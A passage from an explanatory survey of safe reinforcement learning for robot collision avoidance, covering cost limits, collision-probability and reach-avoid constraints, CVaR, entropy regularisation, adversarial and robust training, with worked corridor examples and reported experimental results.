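Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their training keeps returning to policies whose cost is at most slightly above the limit. Policies in between may exceed the limit by more, so the final policy may too. The proof also requires the multiplier's learning rate to shrink relative to the policy's, but in the experiments both rates were constant and the multiplier's was 100 times larger.

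A designer should therefore save several policies from the last part of training and measure the collision cost of each on new runs, with the same noise and randomness that the robot will have in use. In the corridor, measuring five consecutive policies would show the switching between 0.6% and 22.4% that is not visible in the training average. Each measurement needs many runs, because with only 100, an estimated collision probability of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. This sampling error is also why a multiplier that relies on such small batches keeps moving after the policy has stopped changing.

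The multiplier helps to diagnose problems with the limit. If it stays at zero, the limit has no effect, either because the task is easy or because the cost can never reach the limit. If it keeps rising, the limit may be unattainable. For example, a corridor agent on a slippery floor always exceeds a limit of zero collisions, so the penalty keeps growing and the agent moves ever further from the hazard or learns not to set out at all. Longer training would not help in that case, but relaxing the limit or reducing the slips would.

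## Limiting the probability and severity of collisions

A limit on average cost does not determine how that cost is distributed across runs. Suppose the cost of a contact grows with the square of the impact speed, from 1 at 0.1 m/s to 100 at 1 m/s. A robot that scrapes an obstacle at 0.1 m/s in 200 of 1,000 runs then has the same average cost, 0.2 per run, as one that crashes at 1 m/s in two of 1,000 runs and touches nothing in the rest.

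| | Robot that scrapes | Robot that crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Collision probability | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average cost over the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost over the worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 100 |

Both robots meet an average-cost limit of 0.2. A 1% limit on collision probability would rule out the robot that scrapes, and a limit on the cost of the worst runs would rule out the one that crashes. The right choice depends on what the robot might hit, because a shelf can withstand 200 scrapes but a person may not survive one hard impact.

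Discounting also weakens the limit, because later collisions count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 200 steps into a run has only 13% of its full weight. If every collision happened at that point, a limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted number of collisions would allow 37% of runs to end in one.

### Limits on collision probability

A policy is $(1-\delta)$-*safe* if it stays out of unsafe states for the whole run with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

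$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_0, S_1, \dots, S_T \text{ are all safe}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) argue for a probabilistic constraint because a limit on average cost can allow a violation in every run if each violation is small enough.

Limiting the collision probability differs from limiting the expected number of steps in contact only when the robot can keep moving after contact, as it can in Safety-Gymnasium. The expected number of steps in contact is never lower than the collision probability, so a designer can guarantee $(1-\delta)$-safety by limiting the expected contact to $\delta$ steps. This limit may be much stricter than necessary.

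A robot drives beside a wall for 50 steps with a position error of 5 cm and may collide in at most 5% of runs. If a badly calibrated sensor causes the same error throughout a run, a clearance of 8.2 cm is enough. Limiting the expected contact to 0.05 steps per run requires 15.5 cm, because an error large enough to cause a collision keeps the robot in contact for all 50 steps. If the errors are independent from step to step, both limits require about 15.4 cm.

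Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return is lost under the stricter limit, assuming the agent can represent any policy. In a 50-step run with $\delta = 0.05$ and a multiplier of 14 points per step of contact, the bound is 35 points, which is too loose to help in choosing between the two limits in such a short run.

### A gradient for the collision probability

To train under a probability limit, an algorithm has to know how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ affects the chance of a safe run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived an expression for this. Let $G$ be 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. Then

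$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe run}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

The algorithm runs the current policy, and after each safe run it makes all the actions in that run slightly more likely. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a task whose only reward is 1 point for a completely safe run.

After a collision, $G$ is zero and the run adds nothing to the estimate. Suppose the corridor agent takes each path half the time. On the far path 99% of its runs are safe, compared with about 78% on the near path, and each safe run makes the path it took more likely. Only the small difference between these two effects moves the agent toward the far path, so the estimated gradient takes about 300 runs to reach twice its standard error.

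A standard correction is to replace $G$ with $G-1$. The expected gradient stays the same, but safe runs add nothing to it and each collision makes the actions that led to it less likely. In the corridor, this reduces the number of runs from 300 to about 35. Chen and colleagues left the problem open in 2022, but in 2023 they gave an actor-critic version of the gradient, which uses a learned estimate, and proved that it has lower variance.

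In a test of the original gradient, a simulated agent had to cross a 10-by-10 square with five round obstacles. At each step, the agent drew its velocity from a bell curve. Its reward was the negative squared distance to the goal, and the training objective added the probability of a safe run, multiplied by a fixed weight, to this reward. With a weight of 6, the agent learned a path around the obstacles in 40,000 episodes.

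Chen and colleagues then tried weights from 0.5 to 14 and measured each policy's safety over 1,000 runs. Higher weights led to more safe runs and lower returns. The slowest case needed 2,000,000 episodes, far more than anyone could run on a physical robot. The experiment was also a mild test of collision risk, because all the noise came from the policy itself and shifted the agent by only about 0.035 units per step, while the smallest obstacle had a radius of 0.5.

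### Accepting some failures for a shorter path

Even when a planner knows the environment exactly, someone must decide what probability of failure to accept. Older planning methods for tasks that can fail first minimise the probability of failure, then choose the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve that minimum. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) instead searches all policies whose failure probability stays below a chosen limit. Like the corridor agent with a 5% limit, the resulting planner may choose at random between fixed policies at the start of a run.

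In the test, a point-sized robot crosses a square with sides of length 1. It moves 0.1 per step and can turn by up to 60 degrees, with a random error of up to 15 degrees either way. To get past the first obstacle, it can use a gap of 0.30 on the right or take a shorter route through a gap of 0.15 on the left. Otsubo set the failure limit at 5% and simulated 100,000 runs of each policy:

| Policy | Cost of a successful run | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with the outer wall |
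|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible failure probability | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% limit, counting only the cost of successful runs | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| 5% limit, counting the cost of all runs | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |
| As above, with hitting the wall 100 times as costly | 16.28 | 3,083 | 0 |

The policy with the lowest failure probability took the detour to the right in many runs. With the 5% limit, the robot went left more often, which cut the cost of a successful run by 17% and raised the collision rate from about 0.01% to 3%. The change therefore saved about 108 units of cost per additional collision. An operator who considers a collision worse than that should set a stricter limit.

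The collision rate stayed below 5%, probably because the planner uses a discounted approximation that overstates the failure probability. With the discount factor set to 0.999, a successful run of 15 steps adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimate. Otsubo proves that any policy that keeps the approximate failure probability within the limit also keeps the true probability within it.

A limit on the probability of collision treats all collisions alike, so a designer who cares about their severity has to include it in the cost. For example, in the last row of the table, the cost of hitting the wall was 100 times as high. The robot stopped hitting the wall but hit the obstacles in 3,083 runs instead of 2,764, so the total number of collisions hardly changed.

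### Requiring the agent to reach the goal

A robot can meet any limit on collisions by never moving. A *reach-avoid* constraint rules this out by counting waiting forever as a failure, just like a crash. It requires the robot to reach the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with a probability of at least $p$.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to minimise a running cost, such as energy, under this constraint. Their algorithm learns a value $V$ for each state $x$:

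$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min\big\{g(x),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}\Big\}.$$

The function $h$ is $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere, while $g$ is $-M$ at the goal and positive elsewhere. $V$ is therefore $-M$ at the goal and $M$ in an unsafe state. In all other states, $V$ is the discounted average of its values at the possible next states, capped at $g$. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever $V$ is negative, $-V/M$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely.

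This bound becomes too pessimistic on long runs because a successful run of $T$ steps adds only $\gamma^T$ to it. A second network therefore learns $\varphi$, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, and the algorithm trains with $-V/(M\varphi)$. Pan and colleagues do not treat this corrected figure as a certified bound. If the network underestimates $\varphi$, the policy will look safer than it is.

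Even after this correction, the estimate can be well below the true probability. On the corridor's near path, the agent reaches the goal in 77.6% of runs. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the exact values give an estimate of 0.546 before the correction and 0.552 after it. The gap remains because each collision subtracts about as much as each success adds, and $0.776 - 0.224 = 0.552$. In the corridor, setting $p = 0.5$ therefore requires the agent to succeed in about 75% of runs.

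In states where the estimate is at least $p$, the algorithm lowers the running cost and raises the chance of success together. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each. In all other states, it tries only to raise the chance of success.

Two simulated legged robots, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah, had success rates of 94% and 80% with $p = 0.5$ and 10% Gaussian noise in their actions. The rates were 32% and 44% with a simpler value function that gives no signal until the robot reaches the goal. On the PointGoal navigation task, the method succeeded in 78% of runs, compared with 62% for an earlier reach-avoid method after the same amount of training. PointGoal had no action noise, so these experiments don't show how well the method keeps a robot with noisy actions from hitting obstacles.

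On Safety Hopper, the robot hardly moved at $p = 0$. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates with moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply and the success rate barely improved.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given fraction of runs. For a cost $C$ and a tail fraction $\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du,$$

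where the *quantile* $q(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs does not exceed. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the cost of the worst possible run.

If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR adds nothing to a limit on the collision probability $P$. When $P$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains all the collisions, and they make up $P/\alpha$ of it. When $P$ is above $\alpha$, every run in the tail is a collision. Therefore

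$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min(1,\; P/\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, CVaR is 0.12 for the corridor's far path and 1 for the near path. A CVaR limit of 0.2 caps $P$ at 1%, which the designer could have required directly. CVaR is also a poor training signal here because it stays at 1 while the agent lowers its collision probability from 22% to 5%.

The mixed corridor policy, which takes a 22% risk in one run out of five, also has the same CVaR as a policy that takes a 5% risk in every run, because both collide in 5% of runs. Ruling out the mixed policy while allowing the other requires a limit that applies in every state, as the reach-avoid constraint does.

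CVaR becomes useful once the cost is graded, for example by impact speed. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the robot that crashes has a CVaR 20 times that of the robot that scrapes. But at $\alpha = 20\%$, both have a CVaR of 1, so the tail has to be narrow enough to distinguish crashes from scrapes.

The cost can also be graded by the robot's clearance from obstacles. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies a cost once the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle and ends the episode at a smaller collision distance. Such a cost puts near misses in the tail of the cost distribution along with collisions. The designer has to check that a crash incurs a higher total cost than a long, close pass, particularly if the crash ends the episode and so stops further costs from accumulating.

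### Learning the distribution of costs

The direct way to estimate CVaR is to record many runs and average the worst ones. For the robot that crashes, 82% of batches of 100 runs contain no crash. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the estimate uses only the worst run in each batch, so it is 0 in those batches and 100 in the others, while the true value is 20. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) states that sampling methods can have larger errors when the state has many dimensions.

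An alternative is *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns how likely different total future costs of an action are, rather than only their average. An *implicit quantile network* (IQN) takes a state, an action and a fraction $u$, and predicts the $u$-quantile of the future cost. For $u = 0.95$, a cost above the prediction raises it 19 times as strongly as a cost below the prediction lowers it, so the prediction settles where 5% of costs exceed it.

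The training target is the current cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Repeated updates therefore carry information about a crash back to the states that led to it, which improves predictions for other runs that pass through those states. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm averages the predicted quantiles at levels above $1-\alpha$.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines the multiplier method with a learned cost distribution and adjusts the multiplier based on CVaR instead of the average cost. The original version assumes that costs follow a bell curve, so it learns only their mean and variance. For the robot that crashes, a bell curve with the correct mean and variance gives a CVaR of 12 instead of 20 at $\alpha = 1\%$, and 15 instead of 100 at $\alpha = 0.1\%$. A designer worried about rare, violent crashes therefore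 needs a more flexible distribution, such as one made of quantiles.

According to the 2023 paper on trust-region CVaR, WCSAC and a related method by Kim and Oh both violated constraints less often than methods that limit the average cost. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) also computes CVaR from a learned distribution, in this case of returns. Its policy receives $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can adjust the agent's caution after training. The framework in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) uses learned distributions to support limits on the average, the variance, CVaR or the probability of reaching a bad state.

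*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines an implicit quantile network for costs with a multiplier driven by the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of recent episodes' costs. Its agent had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive returns. The paper highlights cost reductions of 19% to 63%, but these come from tasks that limit the robot's speed, not from obstacle avoidance. The method also changes how the agent learns rewards, so the CVaR limit may account for only part of the improvement.

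### Distributional methods for robot navigation

Navigation researchers often apply CVaR to the return instead of a separate collision cost. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average return over its worst outcomes. In the corridor with a collision penalty of 10, the near path has the lower average cost. But over the worst 10% of runs, its average cost is about 18, compared with about 15 for the far path, so an agent with $\alpha = 10\%$ keeps away from the hazard.

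Most of those bad runs on the far path contain no collision. They are slow because the agent had to recover from slips. Optimizing the CVaR of the return makes an agent avoid delays as well as collisions, so a separate collision cost is clearer when only collisions matter.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe two common ways to set $\alpha$ on a robot. The designer can fix it in advance, or the robot can lower it when an obstacle is near or the predicted returns look uncertain. They object that a fixed value doesn't adapt to changing conditions, and that a robot adjusting the value itself relies on sensors that may miss a danger, such as a current pushing a boat towards an obstacle. CVaR also ignores every outcome outside the tail.

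Zhang and colleagues' method gives each quantile its own weight. During training, it varies the weights at random from one decision to the next, by gradually smaller amounts. Once deployed, the robot evaluates each action under the least favourable weights from a permitted set. Zhang and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed tasks across several simulated environments and vehicles. The designer must choose the permitted set, which determines how cautious the robot is.

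### The price of caution

With $\alpha = 1\%$, only ten of every 1,000 runs count towards the tail. As the agent gets safer, fewer of these contain a crash, and a learned distribution can't describe crashes the agent has never experienced. Li and colleagues found that sparse costs lead agents to underestimate danger early in training, and a narrow tail makes this worse. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) counters the underestimation with a network trained to overestimate the probability of failure. This protects the agent while it has little data, but can keep it away from safe shortcuts.

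Too much caution can stop an agent from reaching its goal. Pan and colleagues compared their method with CPPO, which limits the CVaR of total cost, and found that CPPO was too conservative and sometimes had extremely low success rates. However, they set CPPO's cost budget to their own method's average cost, so CPPO had to keep the average cost of its worst runs below the average cost of all runs with their method. The comparison mainly shows how strict a CVaR limit becomes when every step has a cost.

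*DiffCVaR* (2026) gives clearer figures for this trade-off. It combines reinforcement learning with a CVaR constraint on each action. In a test with 30 obstacles, more than in training, it collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 57.6% for plain reinforcement learning. A controller with a CVaR constraint but no learned part collided in 59.6%, so the constraint alone does not explain the lower collision rate. The safer agent's trajectories took 16.25 time units on average instead of 5.85, and 4% of its runs ended without either a collision or a success.

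The safer agent's smallest distance to the obstacles averaged 0.64, compared with 0.77 for plain reinforcement learning, but varied less from run to run. The agent may have avoided collisions mostly by waiting or taking detours, which would also explain why it took nearly three times as long.

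## Preparing the policy for stronger noise than it trained on

A policy that keeps just enough distance for the noise in its training can collide often once the noise grows. Suppose the corridor agent trains with a collision penalty of 20 step costs, on a floor where it has a 1% chance of slipping into the hazard on each move. It takes the near path and collides in 9.6% of runs. If the floor then gets wet and the chance rises to 5%, the same policy collides in 40% of runs. An agent trained on the wet floor would have taken the far path and collided in 2.6% of runs.

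A seemingly generous margin can fail when the noise gets stronger. A robot that drives beside a wall at a clearance of 20 cm collides in 0.16% of runs when its independent errors are 5 cm, and in 68% when they double to 10 cm. Training under a cost limit doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm enforces the limit only for the noise in the simulator.

Designers can simulate the stronger noise during training, but only if they know what it will be. Entropy regularisation can widen the margin even when the training environment has no noise.

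### Entropy regularisation

The *entropy* of a policy in a state measures how random its choice of action is. It is

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s),$$

which is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln n$ if it chooses among $n$ actions with equal probability. Entropy regularisation adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t\big)\Big].$$

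The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much reward the agent gives up for more randomness. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value including future entropy. The policy almost always takes the best action when the temperature is low, and spreads its choices more evenly as the temperature rises.

SAC uses this objective mainly because it helps the agent explore. Massiani and colleagues studied how it affects the finished policy. In their version of cliff walking, the cliff is three cells in the middle of the bottom row and the target is the right-hand column. Each step outside the cliff and target earns −1, and every move goes in the chosen direction. In the *fenced* version, the agent can't choose to step into the cliff. A cell beside the cliff therefore offers only three actions, which limits the entropy there to $\ln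 3 \approx 1.10$, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in an open cell with four actions.

With a temperature of 1, each step beside a fence can thus lose the agent up to 0.29 points. Over the ten cells of the corridor, the loss can reach 2.9 points, more than the two points the agent saves by staying there. The actual loss is smaller, because an agent that moves forward most of the time has less entropy to lose. The fence also affects cells one row away from it. Moving toward the fence from there leads to a cell with less entropy, so the policy makes that move less often, which slightly lowers the entropy of that row too.

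Massiani and colleagues computed the best policies for the fenced grid exactly instead of training them. As the temperature rose, the mode policy's path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When entropy was the only reward, the most likely path from the left side of the grid led to the top left corner instead of the target.

Unlike a SARSA agent, the agent in the fenced grid moves away from the cliff without ever falling. A proximity cost would have a similar effect, but it requires measuring distance, which entropy regularisation doesn't.

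The number of safe actions is a reasonable proxy for the risk from slips, in which a random action replaces the chosen one. A slip is dangerous one time in four beside the cliff and never one row farther out. The number of safe actions is a poorer proxy for the risk from a force that always pushes the same way, such as a sloping floor, because the force makes one particular error much more likely than the others.

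### Why a fixed penalty fails at high temperature

A real robot has no fence, so a penalty $p$ for entering the cliff has to replace it. A higher temperature weakens this penalty's effect. In the unfenced grid, a fall doesn't end the run. The agent stays in the cliff, where it collects the full entropy bonus at every step and no longer loses points for time. The same is true once it reaches the target, so only the penalty makes falling worse.

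If two actions are equally good except that one leads into the cliff and incurs a penalty $p$, a policy with temperature $\alpha$ takes that action $e^{-p/\alpha}$ times as often as the other. With a penalty of 20, the policy chooses the cliff about once for every 22,000 safe choices at a temperature of 2, but about once for every seven at a temperature of 10. Any fixed penalty fails once the temperature is high enough, so the designer has to raise the penalty along with the temperature.

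If a task ends at the goal, a high temperature can let the agent gain by never arriving. With a step cost of 1 and a temperature above about 0.72, the entropy bonus for a random step in open space exceeds the step cost. The grid of Massiani and colleagues doesn't have this problem because the agent stays in the target and keeps collecting the bonus.

Their proofs cover finite problems in which each action has only one possible outcome. They prove that the total entropy of the best policy never falls as the temperature rises. They also prove that a large enough finite penalty brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy for the fenced problem, and makes its mode policy safe as long as nothing disturbs the actions. The evidence that higher entropy makes the mode policy withstand noise comes from experiments, not proofs.

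### The Pendulum and Hopper tests

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC without external noise, at ten fixed temperatures, on two standard simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent balances a pendulum that starts upright. The reward encourages the agent to tilt the pendulum towards 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold it, and reaching 90 degrees counts as a failure. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling.

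They then ran the mode policies with uniform random noise added to every command, for 100 episodes per setting. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. The noise is relative to the strongest command the agent can give:

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 50% | Pendulum, noise up to 90% | Hopper, noise up to 20% | Hopper, noise up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
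| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% | 95% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 83% |

Raising the temperature helped up to a point, but at 1.0 the Hopper agents failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, and results varied widely between training runs.

In both tasks, a failure ended the episode, so the agent lost all future entropy bonuses. This loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature, which may be why the fixed penalties still worked in these tests.

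The return fell as the temperature rose. The pendulum stood more upright, further from the rewarded angle, and the Hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, some Hopper agents learned to stand still. They count as successes in the table because they don't fall, but a delivery robot that stood still would fail at its task. Neither task involves navigation, so the results don't show how far a given temperature would move a robot's path from an obstacle.

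A designer can train this way without estimating the noise, but needs an estimate to choose the temperature. No formula converts a temperature into the strength of noise that a policy will withstand, so the practical approach is to train at several temperatures and test each mode policy with the strongest noise expected. Designers often lower the temperature during training, but Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters.

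### Training with noise or an adversary

If the designer can estimate the stronger noise, it is easy to add to the simulator, and overestimating it may do little harm. For example, if the corridor agent trains for the wet floor and the floor stays dry, the far path adds about 2.4 moves per run and still prevents almost all collisions.

However, random noise rarely produces the most dangerous sequences. With a 2.5% chance of a slip, the two slips in a row that cause a collision on the far path occur in only about one run in 170. *Adversarial training* makes such sequences more common by adding a second agent, the adversary, which learns to choose the most harmful disturbances. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The two train in turns, with one policy fixed while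 the other improves.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways for an adversary to disturb actions. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar a$ the adversary's, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1 that limits the adversary's influence:

| Formulation | Action carried out | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
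| Probabilistic | $\bar a$ with probability $\beta$, otherwise $a$ | A sudden push |
| Noisy | $(1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\bar a$ at every step | A constant force, or a robot heavier than expected |

Suppose the Point robot commands a forward push of 0.5, the adversary chooses −1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. In the noisy formulation, the motor receives 0.35. In the probabilistic formulation, the motor usually receives 0.5, but on about one step in ten it receives −1, which is full power in reverse.

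The probabilistic formulation closely resembles the corridor's slips, in which a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. An adversary that replaced actions equally often would always choose the move into the hazard. This would raise the chance of a dangerous slip from 2.5% to 10% per move, and the agent would collide in 65% of runs on the near path and about 10% on the far path. Training against this adversary therefore prepares the agent for a corridor where random slips are four times as common.

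Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic formulation always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. In the noisy formulation, the optimal policy may have to be random so that the adversary can't tailor its disturbance to a known action. Replacing such a policy with its mode policy after training could remove part of its protection.

### How well adversarial training works

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues reported that their methods made policies robust to sudden disturbances and changes in mass, and also improved performance without any disturbance. However, *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later tested the probabilistic version and found it lacking in robustness.

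Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training a separate adversary. They assume that the error $\delta$ in each component of an action never exceeds a bound $b$, and learn a second value function that expects the worst such error at every future step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta|\le b} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

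The algorithm then updates the policy to improve a weighted mixture of the ordinary value and this pessimistic one. When the two values would change the policy in conflicting ways, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change.

They compared this method with ordinary TD3, TD3 with random action noise in training, and the two older adversarial methods. The table gives average returns for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Hopper:

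| Training | Ant, undisturbed | Ant, random noise | Ant, worst-case noise | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, random noise | Hopper, worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 621 |
| TD3 with random noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 | 2,887 | 2,814 | 778 |
| Tessler and colleagues (better of two) | 705 | 439 | 56 | 2,865 | 2,830 | 806 |
| Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 | 3,618 | 3,433 | 914 |

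The random-noise columns are the most relevant to ordinary motor noise. In those columns, adding random noise to training greatly helped on Hopper but lowered the return on Ant. It is easy enough to try first, but a designer can't assume that it will help.

The older adversarial methods lost 9% of the undisturbed return on Hopper and 87% on Ant. Nie and colleagues' own method had no such loss and did best in every column of their results table. They ran the older methods themselves as baselines, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

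The method requires a bound on the noise. In a test on the two-legged Walker2d robot with errors of up to 0.2, policies trained with a bound between 0.20 and 0.25 were the most robust. Gaussian noise has no bound, so the designer must decide which errors are rare enough to ignore. The tasks reward walking and contain no obstacles, so a high return under noise doesn't show that collisions are unlikely.

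An adversary that chooses its own strength can ruin training, because it can always do more harm by pushing harder. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this by rewarding the adversary for the ratio

$$\frac{\text{expected total cost to the agent}}{\text{expected total squared disturbance}}.$$

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples, and so the designer doesn't have to set a separate penalty for large disturbances.

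Lee and Lee tested the resulting policies with a force outside the range permitted in training. On a simulated double pendulum, their method had the lowest cost of those compared at every force level, including the one outside the training range. It also did best for eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the adversary had applied only forces in training. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, where falling over doesn't end the run. Lee and Lee note that the ratio gives no formal guarantee against the worst possible disturbance.

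### Planning for a range of slip probabilities

A designer may know that the chance of a slip lies somewhere between 0.5% and 5% without knowing where. A *robust Markov decision process* represents this with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities. The best robust policy has the highest expected return under the least favourable member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[\text{return}].$$

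With a collision penalty of 20, the expected total costs in the corridor are:

| Chance of a slip into the hazard, per move | Near path | Far path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 16.1 | 12.5 |

The 5% chance is the worst case for both paths, so a robust planner takes the far one. The far path takes 1.2 more steps per run than the other if the floor is dry, and 3.6 fewer if it is wet.

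Finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Planners usually make the problem tractable by assuming that the worst case in each state is independent of the worst case in other states. This can make the policy too cautious. For example, a steady wind pushes a drone in one direction, but a planner that treats each state separately assumes that the wind will push the drone toward every obstacle, whichever side it is on.

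Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, address another weakness of worst-case planning, which is that several policies can be equally good in the worst case but differ in other cases. Suppose the corridor agent has two far paths of equal length. One crosses a floor that always has a 5% slip chance, and the other crosses a floor where the chance is between 0.5% and 5%. A robust planner ranks the two paths equally, although the second can't be worse and may be much better. Abate and colleagues require a *best-effort* policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all the permitted probabilities and better under at least one.

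They tested this in slippery gridworlds with 100 to 10,000 cells. For every direction, the agent could choose between an action with a fixed slip probability and one whose slip probability could be lower but never higher. PRISM, a standard planning program, chose the better action in 21% to 90% of cells, depending mainly on which action came first in the model's description. A second planning pass compared the equally robust actions and chose the one with the best possible outcome. This raised the share to 100% and at most roughly doubled computing time.

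The extra pass makes the plan no less safe in the worst case, but it only breaks ties, so it would not send the corridor agent back to the near path even if the floor is probably dry. In the test grids, a slip leaves the agent in place and can't push it into an obstacle, so the experiments show that the tie-breaking works but provide no evidence about collision rates.

### Varying the simulator's parameters

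Robust planning needs an explicit model of the transitions, which is rarely available for a robot with continuous motion. *Domain randomisation* is a simpler alternative for training in simulation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws quantities such as mass, friction or noise strength from ranges the designer chooses.

The agent then maximises its average return over these draws, so rare conditions have little influence. If nine out of ten corridor episodes have a slip chance of 0.5% and the tenth, on a wet floor, has 5%, the average return is −11.3 for the near path and −12.1 for the far path. An agent that can't tell the floors apart takes the near path and collides in 40% of its runs on the wet floor. Drawing the wet floor more often would make it take the far path, so the designer has to choose the frequencies as carefully as the ranges.

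Training only on the worst parameters avoids this averaging but fails if some of them are impossible to handle. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that enters an extreme snowstorm at high speed. If every policy crashes, all policies are equally good in the worst case, and the car learns nothing about milder weather from an adversary that keeps choosing this storm.

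Feasibility-guided exploration learns which parameters are manageable while it trains the policy. It mixes episodes that use three kinds of parameters: those drawn at random, those the policy has not yet learned to handle, and those it once handled but now does badly on. The policy's input includes the parameters, so the robot must be able to measure or estimate them when deployed.

So and colleagues compared the new method with domain randomisation, adversarial training and six other ways of choosing training conditions. It had the highest safety rate across the tasks, which included driving and flying a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Its policies covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than those of the best existing method. In the driving task, the car sometimes had to overtake through a tight gap, which random draws almost never produced. The new method trained its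 policy on this situation far more often than VDS, one of the competing methods, and its car got through where the VDS car crashed.

The tasks had no reward other than staying safe, so these results don't show how much the caution would reduce speed or task success. The method also assumes that the same actions always have the same outcome, so one safe run is enough to prove that a set of parameters is manageable. With random slips, one safe run would prove very little, because even the corridor's near path is safe in most runs.

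## Correcting dangerous actions before they are carried out

Penalties, cost limits and noisier simulators change what a policy learns, but they don't check its actions before the robot carries them out, so collisions remain possible during and after training.

During training, most agents learn that a move is dangerous by making it, and even COX-Q, which caps exploration, caused thousands of collisions and road departures. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the system moves, so they aim only to keep failures rare. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training under a cost limit cannot guarantee safety either, because nobody has proved how the trained policy will behave in every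 state and a limit above zero explicitly allows some violations.

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a collision. To do this, it needs information the agent usually lacks, such as a model of the robot's motion and the positions of the obstacles. The filter doesn't have to be able to do the task itself, so it can protect the robot as soon as training starts, when the policy still acts almost at random.

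### Shields that block listed actions

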